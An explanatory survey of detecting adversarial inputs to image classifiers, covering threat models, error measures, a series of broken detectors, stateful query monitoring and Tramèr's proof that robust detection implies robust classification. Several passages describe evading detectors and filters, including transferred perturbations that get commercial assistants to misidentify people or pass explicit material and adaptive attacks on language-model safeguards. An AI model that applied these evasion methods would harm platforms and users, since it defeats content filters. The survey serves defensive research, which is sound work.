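# Detecting adversarial examples at test time: why detectors fail and what labels on test inputs add

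## What adversarial examples are and what a detector must do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a trained classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to give each new input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". Sending changed inputs to a classifier already in use, without altering the model, is an evasion attack. Tampering with the training data or the model itself is a different attack, called poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates demonstrations of evasion attacks on spam filters to 2004, and an effective method against neural networks to 2013, when two research groups found it independently.

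Defenders have tried training the classifier to give the right label despite the change, and adding a detector that rejects suspect inputs instead of labelling them.

The standard example of an evasion attack is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show why someone would bother with such an attack, which critics could fairly question for years. They computed faint changes against publicly available image models, then showed the changed pictures to commercial assistants, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose internals they could not see. In hundreds of attempts to make the assistants misidentify a person or pass explicit material, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the system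 and the task. They used only basic techniques that the field has known for a decade.

Many real attackers don't try to make their changes hard to see. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from two Chinese social platforms and found over 4,000 explicit pictures that advertisers had distorted to get past automatic filters. The advertisers had blurred the pictures, added noise or texture, or turned them grey to defeat filters that rely on skin colour. Viewers could see the distortion but could still tell what the pictures showed, which was all the advertisers needed. Of these images, 35.6% passed all four of the filters that the researchers tried. The study counted only images that had already passed at least one filter, so this isn't the filters' failure rate on explicit images in general. NIST describes a similar case, in which researchers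 went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring.

### The attacker's budget and knowledge

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so any claim that it works must come with a threat model, which defines what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

Most research settles the second of these with a budget, which is a limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon) on the distance $d$ between the clean input $x$ and the changed input $\hat{x}$. The attacker may submit any $\hat{x}$ with $d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon$. The two most common distances are $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The $\ell_2$ distance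 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Two changes of nearly the same size in $\ell_2$ distance can differ greatly in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white gives about 1.73. In $\ell_\infty$ distance, the white pixel is about 32 times larger a change. A robustness figure therefore means little without the distance and $\epsilon$ it refers to.

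The budget is also a stand-in for what people care about, which is whether a human would still give the input the same label. It makes the mathematics possible, but it excludes many of the distorted advertisements because they lie far outside any small $\epsilon$. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Beyond Perturbations*, using the example of a large coloured rectangle laid over an explicit picture. They drop the budget and allow any test input, but most work on detectors keeps the budget.

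A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters, and can therefore use optimisation to find an adversarial example. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts at the clean image, computes how each pixel value affects the classifier's score for the wrong label, shifts all the values in the direction that raises that score, brings the result back within the budget if it has left it, and repeats. A black-box attacker sees little or nothing of the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. The attacker can also build the example on a different model and rely on it to fool the target too, as Zhang and colleagues did. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

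Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test every detector against three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier alone and doesn't know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and looks for an input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

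A fixed attack follows a set procedure that takes no account of the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. A detector must at least stop fixed attacks, but one that does may still be useless against anyone who has read its description. According to NIST, the purpose of testing against the best-informed attacker is to learn how the system performs in the worst case, even if few real attackers know that much.

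### Three ways to count errors

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines detectors so that they can be compared with ordinary classifiers. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the source of clean inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. A classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ always outputs one of the labels. A detector $f_{\text{det}}$ is a classifier with one extra output, $\bot$, which means "rejected". This definition also covers designs that put a separate alarm beside the classifier, since the pair can be treated as a single function that outputs $\bot$ whenever the alarm goes off.

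The *risk* is the ordinary error rate, with no attacker about:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

$\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over clean inputs. The risk is therefore the share of clean inputs that do not get their correct label.

The *robust risk* brings in the attacker:

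$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{clf}}(\hat{x})\neq y\}\Big]$$

The maximum makes this measure demanding, because an input counts as an error if even one allowed change makes the classifier give a wrong label. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

The *robust risk with detection* is the version for a classifier that may reject:

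$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{det}}(x)\neq y \ \text{ or }\ f_{\text{det}}(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

An input counts as safe if the detector labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every changed version within the budget. Robust accuracy with detection is the fraction of inputs that are safe.

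Suppose a detector is given 1,000 clean photographs, labels 930 correctly, mislabels 20 and rejects 50. Its risk is 7%, since the 20 mislabeled and 50 rejected photographs all count as failures. Suppose also that an attacker can alter 180 of the 930, using only allowed changes, so that the detector accepts and mislabels them. The robust risk with detection is then 25% (the original 70 failures plus the 180), and the robust accuracy with detection is 75%.

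The 50 rejected photographs count as errors even though the detector mislabeled none of them. If rejecting clean inputs didn't count as an error, a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score, because it would never mislabel an adversarial example, but it would be useless. Requiring the detector to label clean inputs correctly prevents this.

By contrast, this definition does not count rejecting a *changed* input as an error. That is reasonable when the attacker wants a wrong label to be accepted, such as "harmless" for an explicit picture. It is less reasonable when the attacker would be satisfied with a rejection, for instance one that blocks a rival's legitimate content. A detector could have excellent robust accuracy with detection and still be easy to abuse in this way.

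### False alarms and misses

Papers on detectors often also report the false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the false negative rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs that it accepts. Both terms apply to any filter, but what counts as positive depends on the filter's job. For the ad blockers in *AdVersarial* (2018), which recognise advertisements by their appearance, a false negative is an advertisement that reaches the user and a false positive is ordinary content that the blocker hides. Attackers can exploit both kinds of error. For example, a website can find out which visitors use a blocker by planting a harmless element that the blocker will mistake for an advertisement.

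Most detectors score how suspicious an input is and reject everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs, so neither rate means much without the other. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset for which the detectors' designers had made no claims. Against a zero-knowledge attacker, who doesn't know a detector is in use, catching 70% of adversarial examples meant rejecting 40% of clean images. At those rates, a stream of 10,000 clean images and 100 adversarial ones would produce 4,000 false alarms and 70 correct detections.

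The false negative rate also depends on which attacks the experimenters ran. A detector can have a low rate against a few fixed attacks and still have a very high robust risk, because robust risk is defined by the worst allowed change to each input, while the experiment tests only the changes those attacks produce.

### Certification, data and computing time

The same gap affects every experimental figure for robustness, because an attack may fail either because the defence is sound or because the attack is poor. Certification avoids this problem. A classifier is certified at a given input, for a given distance and $\epsilon$, if there is a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters its answer. One certification method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and outputs the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, one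 can prove that no change below a certain $\ell_2$ size would alter the output.

Robust accuracy is much lower when it must be proved than when it is measured by running attacks. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, Tramèr put the best robust accuracy of any classifier trained without extra data at about 79%, judged by the attacks that researchers had run, and the best certified robust accuracy at 39%. These figures date from 2022 and come from two different classifiers. When a method can't certify an input, it has failed to rule out an attack, but there may not be one. A certificate covers only changes within its own limit, under its own distance measure, so it doesn't protect against the coloured rectangle.

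In principle, one could certify any classifier by brute force, trying every allowed change to an input and checking the answer each time. For one CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ images, far too many for any computer to check. But brute force needs no extra training examples, so it doesn't increase *sample complexity*, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Its problem is *computational complexity*, or running time. A method is efficient if its running time is practical, which theorists take to mean that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). Tramèr's proof that detection and correct classification are nearly equivalent preserves sample complexity but not efficiency.

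### Why detection looked easier

That near-equivalence surprised people because they expected the option to reject to help a lot. By 2017 researchers had published many defences meant to classify adversarial examples correctly, and most of them didn't work. Carlini and Wagner describe the turn to detection as a response to that failure. Detection seems easier because a detector doesn't have to identify the panda in a picture, only flag that something about the picture is off. The definitions partly support this intuition. Any classifier is also a detector that never rejects, and for such a detector the robust risk with detection equals the robust risk. So detection can't be harder than classification at the same $\epsilon$.

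The expectation also rested on the assumption that adversarial examples carry some trace that natural inputs lack. If they did, a fairly simple statistical test might find it, and many published detectors are simple tests of this kind. Carlini and Wagner challenged the assumption by evading all ten detectors they examined. NIST now describes detection as about as challenging as building any other defence. Researchers still propose new detectors. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one neural network to another, repeats the warning that a detector must be tested against attacks that take it into account.

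It is unclear whether detection can be made reliable against an attacker who knows how the detector works. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) still treat it as a fundamental question whether a model can detect the adversarial inputs on which it might err. They consider the question more pressing now that AI systems read web pages and documents for users.

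The other question is whether the inputs a system receives in use can help with detection, with or without their correct labels. A detector in the sense defined above evaluates each input alone. An attacker who finds one input that the system gets wrong can send it a thousand times, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such inputs may look normal individually but suspicious as a group. Correct labels for some of the inputs would presumably help more, but someone has to supply them, which isn't always possible. For example, a messaging platform may train its system on public messages and then also use it on private ones, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to read and label.

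## How detectors look for adversarial inputs and why adaptive attacks defeat them

Detectors differ mainly in how they score suspicion, because their designers make different guesses about how an adversarial example differs from a natural input.

### Learning from examples of attacks

The most direct method is to train a network to recognise adversarial examples. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra label for them. They trained an ordinary classifier, made adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new classifier on the original inputs with their usual labels and the adversarial ones with the extra label. Other groups left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to tell natural inputs from adversarial ones. Some gave this second network the image itself, and others gave it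 the activations from the classifier's inner layers.

Grosse and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra label for adversarial examples. They argued that since a classifier does well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on adversarial examples, the adversarial examples must follow a different statistical distribution, which a network can learn to distinguish. They tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. On two of the three datasets, the extra label caught more than 80% of adversarial examples. On the third it caught few, but an attacker had to change the inputs by 150% more to fool the classifier.

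The argument may well hold for a fixed collection of adversarial examples, but the attacker chooses which examples to send and can do so after the defender has finished training. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) similarly objected in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that designers can train second networks only on the attacks available to them, and that nobody knows what share of possible attacks those cover.

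### Measuring how unusual an input is

Feinman and colleagues therefore wanted a detector that was not modelled on any particular attack. Very few of the possible arrangements of coloured pixels look like a photograph. Researchers picture natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible images. The reasoning is that a change that fools the classifier without altering what the picture shows must have pushed the image off this surface.

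To measure the distance from the surface, Feinman and colleagues used the classifier's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. Call that list $\phi(x)$ for an input $x$. If the classifier gives $x$ the label $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training inputs with that label, the density score is

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

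A training input adds nearly 1 to the sum if its list of numbers is close to that of $x$, and nearly 0 if it is far. The constant $\sigma$ sets what distance counts as close. An altered panda image that the classifier labels a gibbon should get a low score, because its list of numbers should be unlike those of real gibbons. Feinman and colleagues recognized that the score would miss altered images that land very near the wrong class, so they added another measure, described below, for those cases.

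Other designs used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Natural images hardly vary along the last patterns, and adversarial examples seemed to put unusual weight there. One design checked these weights for the input image, and another did the same for the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. A third gave the classifier only the leading patterns, so that an attacker could gain nothing by changing the rest.

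Grosse and colleagues also tested whole batches of inputs. Their two-sample test takes a batch $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of known clean inputs and a batch $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ of suspect ones and estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x'_i)\right)$$

The test searches a family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two batches. If the difference is much larger than chance would produce, the batches probably have different sources. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to detect a difference. An operator can use such a test to detect that an attack is under way, but not to identify the inputs responsible.

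### Measuring whether the answer is stable

Feinman and colleagues also proposed an uncertainty score based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. They ran each image through the classifier 50 times with different units switched off and computed how much the outputs varied. They expected the outputs to stay nearly the same for natural images and to vary more for adversarial ones. Combining this score with the density score gave an AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

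A detector can also disturb the image instead of the network. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial examples. They reduced the number of colour levels or smoothed the image, ran the classifier on both the original and the simplified version, and rejected the input if the two outputs differed too much. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, a detector combining these methods caught 98% of adversarial examples on handwritten digits and 85% on photographs. None of the eleven attacks tested took the defence into account. Xu and colleagues thought their method would make adaptive attacks considerably harder, but wrote that its robustness against them needed further study. Roth and colleagues later built a detector on a similar idea, adding random noise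 to the input and measuring how the classifier's scores shifted.

### What the attacker gains by knowing the detector

An attacker needs an input within the perturbation budget that the classifier gets wrong. If there is a detector, the input's suspicion score must also stay below the threshold for being flagged.

An attacker can target a detector in the same way as a classifier. The detector computes its score from the pixels, so an attacker who has its parameters can work out how each pixel affects the score. The search described in the previous section can then look for an input that gets both a wrong label and a low suspicion score. A classifier with a detector is just a classifier with one more possible output, so methods for attacking classifiers also apply to the pair.

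The detector is safe only if no input meets all the conditions, which a test with a few fixed attacks can't show.

Some detector scores are hard to search against because they involve randomness or because small changes to the pixels don't change them. The search may then fail to find adversarial inputs that evade the detector, even though such inputs exist.

### Ten detectors under attack

Carlini and Wagner tested this reasoning on ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose detection. They had to reimplement seven of the detectors because the designers had not released their code.

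They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each image they looked for the smallest change, in $\ell_2$ distance, that would produce a chosen wrong label. A detector can help by making the attack fail or by forcing it to use a larger change than it would need against the unprotected classifier. On MNIST the average change against the unprotected classifier was 2.05.

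They first tested each detector against the zero-knowledge attacker. If it survived, they tested it against the attacker with perfect knowledge. They used the limited-knowledge attacker only on detectors that had stopped the weakest attacker and failed against the strongest, since the outcome was otherwise clear in advance.

| What the detector checks | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
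|---|---|---|
| Extra label for attacks | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; poor on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded; average change 2.26 on MNIST |
| Second network reading the image | Caught 98% on MNIST; poor on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded; average change 2.31 on MNIST |
| Second network reading inner layers (CIFAR-10 only) | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded; change 34% larger but still invisible |
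| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST; no signal on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST |
| Leading components only (MNIST only) | Not reported | Easier to fool than almost any ordinary image network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% with 37% false alarms on MNIST, 56% with 40% on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| Two-sample test on batches | Missed a batch of 100, and one of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
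| Density in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST; failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST; average change 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; average change 3.68 on MNIST, five times the usual on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of the weaker adversarial examples | Succeeded with no larger change |

Several detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them. Their designers had reported much better results because they tested against older, weaker attacks. For example, the network that reads inner layers caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple methods. Against the stronger method that Carlini and Wagner used, it caught 81% and rejected more than a quarter of clean images.

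Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much. To imitate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a classifier with the extra label on each half, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The attack worked 98% of the time, as often as against unprotected classifiers, and needed changes only 4% larger. Against the density score, the attacker did as well with a separate 5% of the training data as with the defender's own data. Against dropout, 90% of the adversarial examples transferred, rising to 98% when the attacker allowed changes 15% larger.

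### Why success on digits did not carry over

Four of the detectors worked against an unaware attacker on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner traced the clearest case to the border of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training images. A typical attack adds faint noise everywhere, including the border, and the noise shows up in those components, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was blank. An attacker can evade it by leaving the border alone. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, so adversarial and natural images did not differ detectably on that dataset.

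The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. In the classifier's internal activations, most of the altered images were more typical of the wrong class than the originals were of the right one. Feinman and colleagues had seen early signs of this on MNIST when they plotted the score at each step of an attack. Density fell for the correct class and rose for the wrong one. They took this to mean that the image was moving towards the wrong class without quite reaching it, but on CIFAR-10 most images evidently did reach it.

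An adversarial image may well be unusual as an image, but the manifold picture fails in practice because detectors compute the density score using the network that the attacker has just fooled. Carlini and Wagner suspected that the method did better on MNIST because it effectively compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the training set, which was already known to make MNIST harder to attack.

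They concluded that no known property separates adversarial examples from natural images in general. They did not prove that no such property exists, but their conclusion means that a difference found on one dataset with one attack may be specific to that dataset or attack.

### Attacks too weak to prove anything

The dropout detector was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Their first attack combined the classifier and the uncertainty score into a single objective, as they had done for other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The uncertainty score varied too widely for the search to balance it against the other aims. They then looked for images that many copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all mislabel in the same way, since uncertainty is low when the copies agree. This attack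 succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector withstands a fully informed attacker.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, also got past the combined feature-squeezing detector with little visible distortion to the images. The 85% and 98% detection rates held for the attacks and settings that Xu and colleagues tested.

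By 2020 most designers knew that they had to try adaptive attacks, but many tried poor ones. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations, including the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues. No single method worked on every defence, so the researchers had to study each one and fit the attack to its weak point. This is hard for someone who has just built the defence and hopes that it works.

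Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini offered a partial remedy in their 2022 paper, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Their test slightly alters the defended network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The experimenter then runs the attack on the altered network. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure against the real defence is no evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Passing it doesn't show that an attack is strong enough for the real defence.

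### Watching a series of queries

All of the detectors above except the two-sample test judge one input at a time. An operator who runs a classifier as an online service can also look at earlier inputs. Xu and colleagues had pointed out that this might help against someone trying to get malware past a filter. The attacker needs only one success, but the defender's odds improve if they can notice the failed attempts.

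Black-box attackers who learn by querying a model send many queries, each similar to the last. Stateful detectors look for this pattern. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) review earlier stateful detectors in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. An early system compared each query only with others from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by opening several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, prevented this by keeping one database for all accounts. It cuts each image into pieces, stores short fingerprints of some of them, and flags a new query when too many of its fingerprints match those of an earlier one.

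Blacklight compares images using a quick approximation because a proper comparison is slow. An attacker can therefore look for queries that are nearly identical to the eye but differ under the approximation. Lee and colleagues did this by making small, scattered changes to each query. An earlier adaptive method, OARS, probes the detector to find how much random noise will prevent a match, then adds that much.

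Similarity also causes false alarms, because harmless queries can resemble each other. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 images, each a sequence of 50 queries, and it flagged every one. It also flagged 97 of 100 sequences made of noisy copies of a harmless picture, and all 100 sequences of stills from a fixed camera. After they tuned it to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 53 of the 100 attacks.

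Lee and colleagues' own detector adds a second stage. It first collects similar queries, using fingerprints that depend on a secret random number, and then examines the classifier's confidence over the collected sequence. An attacker bases each query on the answer to the previous one, so the confidence drifts in a pattern that a standard statistical test can detect. They argue that camera stills show no such pattern, even though they look alike. On the same sequences, the new detector flagged all 100 attacks and nothing else. A camera that slowly approached an object would presumably also produce a drift, and the results for stills from two video collections don't establish how often that would happen in practice.

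Lee and colleagues also tried OARS on the new detector, using 20 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. On ImageNet, the same attacks had beaten Blacklight for 35% or 55% of the images, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10, they had failed against Blacklight too, so those results don't distinguish the two detectors.

In their discussion, Lee and colleagues write that OARS does produce adversarial examples, but only with so much noise that the attack is pointless. This is consistent with the 0% result only if that figure leaves out heavily distorted images. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker who needs an invisible change, but the advertisers that Yuan and colleagues studied would not mind the noise as long as viewers could still tell what the picture showed. The experiment also tests only the stage that looks for similar queries. An attacker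 who knew about the second stage would try to hide the drift in confidence, and Lee and colleagues don't report such an attempt.

Stateful detectors cannot detect an attack that needs no queries. Zhang and colleagues, for example, worked out their changes on public models, so there was no series of near-identical queries to find.

### Whether a detector still raises the attacker's cost

Defenders often reply that a detector needn't be unbeatable to be useful, since slowing an attacker down is better than nothing. Grosse and colleagues made this case in 2017. They knew that optimisation-based attacks could get past their detector, but replied in a footnote that such attacks take more computation.

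The measurements partly support this reply. Carlini and Wagner found that evading the extra-label detector took a change about 10% larger, a difference no viewer would notice. Evading the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 took a change five times as large, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. On MNIST, evading the dropout or density detector took changes large enough for people to begin to see them, which is a real obstacle for an attacker who must stay hidden. The extra computation is a weak deterrent, because an attacker does it once and can then reuse the finished example for as long as it works.

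The case for stateful detectors is stronger. Lee and colleagues report that the two attacks they used needed about 20,000 to 35,000 queries to defeat an undefended classifier, while their detector flagged the attacks after 20 to 45 queries on average. Even the recent attacks that NIST describes, which need fewer than 1,000 queries, would usually need far more than 45. If the operator closes the account after detection, the attacker can't replace it with more computing power. How much the attacker loses depends on how hard it is to open another account, which has little to do with machine learning.

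A detector may also be useful against attackers who don't adapt to it. The dropout detector caught 95% of CIFAR-10 attacks from an attacker unaware of it. But an operator who relies on this assumes that no attacker will read the paper describing the detector.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

New detectors still appear regularly, and not all of their designers test them against an attacker who knows about the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds simple statistics of an image to a small classifier. Its experiments cover three standard attacks, a collection of ready-made adversarial images, and images designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, allows 2% false alarms and measures how well its detector carries over to other datasets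 and attack methods. Detecting unfamiliar attacks is useful, but it doesn't show that a detector can withstand an attack adapted to evade it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past twelve recent safeguards for language models.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a detector against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The detector uses a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on, and reduce the pattern of matches, including how it shifts when they blur or move the image slightly, to 43 numbers. A small network then judges whether the pattern looks natural. With one of the three models they tried, the AUC on CIFAR-10 and STL-10,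 another set of photographs, fell from between 97% and 100% against fixed attacks to between 77% and 86% against attacks that took the detector into account. The full detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence.

The AUC of around 80% may be high only because the adaptive attack was weak. In the same test, an older detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from typical ones, kept an AUC of 74% on CIFAR-10. When the same two researchers attacked a simplified version of that detector in another paper, its AUC dropped to 0.55%, meaning that nearly every adversarial image looked less suspicious than the clean ones. The underlying models differ, so the comparison isn't proof, but a gap that large usually means the first attack was weak.

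*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports the strongest results against adaptive attacks among these recent detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. At each training step, they make images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, then train the verifier to give those images their original, correct labels. In use, the classifier picks a label, and the system rejects the image if the verifier assigns that label too low a probability. They set the threshold so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

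They then attacked every detector directly, using its own score, on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, 97% to 100% of the adversarial images got past four older types of detector, and 51% to 57.5% got past the verifier. The verifier was trained on only one of the three attack procedures, but it did about as well against the other two.

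This is clearly better, though an attacker who can choose among several images will need only about two on average. The improvement also depends on the distance measure. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.0, about 95% of adversarial images got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10. Image size may explain part of this difference. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of only 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows changes well beyond those in training. The same shift in an STL-10 image at its original size of 96 by 96 pixels gives a distance of about 5.2, which makes a limit of 3.0 comparatively strict.

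Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the system to find out which of them mattered. They had used "activation signatures", patterns in the classifier's inner layers that mark genuine members of each class, to make the training attacks harder to spot. Without the signatures, the verifier became slightly harder to get past, though it labelled clean CIFAR-10 images less accurately. Without the training on adversarial images, 99.8% of attacks got through. Most of the protection therefore comes from training a second classifier to label adversarial images correctly, which is the task that detection was supposed to avoid. As usual, this training lowers accuracy on clean images. The verifier labels 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks.

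## The proof that a robust detector yields a robust classifier

The most successful of the recent detectors got most of its protection from a second network that had learned to label adversarial images correctly. Tramèr proved more generally that any detector that withstands changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier needs no further training data, but it may take too long to run in practice.

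### The theorem and the construction

Suppose that a detector $f_{\text{det}}$ has risk $\alpha$ and, at distance $\epsilon$, robust risk with detection $\beta$. By Theorem 4 in Tramèr's paper, one can then construct a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ with

$$R(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \beta$$

The distance $d$ can be any metric. A metric is a measure of distance that is zero only between an input and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ distances are both metrics.

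The detector in the earlier example labelled 930 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly and was safe on 750 of them against every change within $\epsilon$. The classifier constructed from it would also label at least 930 clean photographs correctly. On at least 750, it would keep giving the right label under every change up to $\epsilon/2$, without rejecting anything.

The classifier works as follows on an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may or may not have changed:

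1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for some $x'$ that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for $x'$.
3. If there is no such $x'$, output a random label.

In step 2 the classifier returns the label of an accepted neighbour of the input it received. If the detector is robust at the original clean input, every accepted neighbour has the right label, so it doesn't matter which one the search finds.

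### Why it works

The claim about clean inputs is the easier of the two to prove. When the detector labels a clean input, the classifier outputs the same label. If the detector rejects the input instead, the definition counts the rejection as an error, so the classifier can't do worse and may do better.

For the other half, suppose that a clean input $x$ has correct label $y$ and that an attacker has found an $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ that the classifier mislabels. Tramèr shows that the detector must then also fail on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$. The wrong label can have come from any of the three steps.

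- The detector accepted $\hat{x}$ and gave it the wrong label. Since $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, it is also within $\epsilon$, so the detector is not robust at $x$.
- The detector rejected $\hat{x}$, and the search found an accepted $x'$ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$. The attacker could therefore have sent $x'$ straight to the detector, which would have accepted it and mislabelled it.
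- The search found nothing, and the random label was wrong. But $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so the search covered it. The detector must reject the clean input $x$, which counts as an error.

So the classifier fails at $\epsilon/2$ only on inputs where the detector fails at $\epsilon$. Averaging over all clean inputs gives the bound $\beta$.

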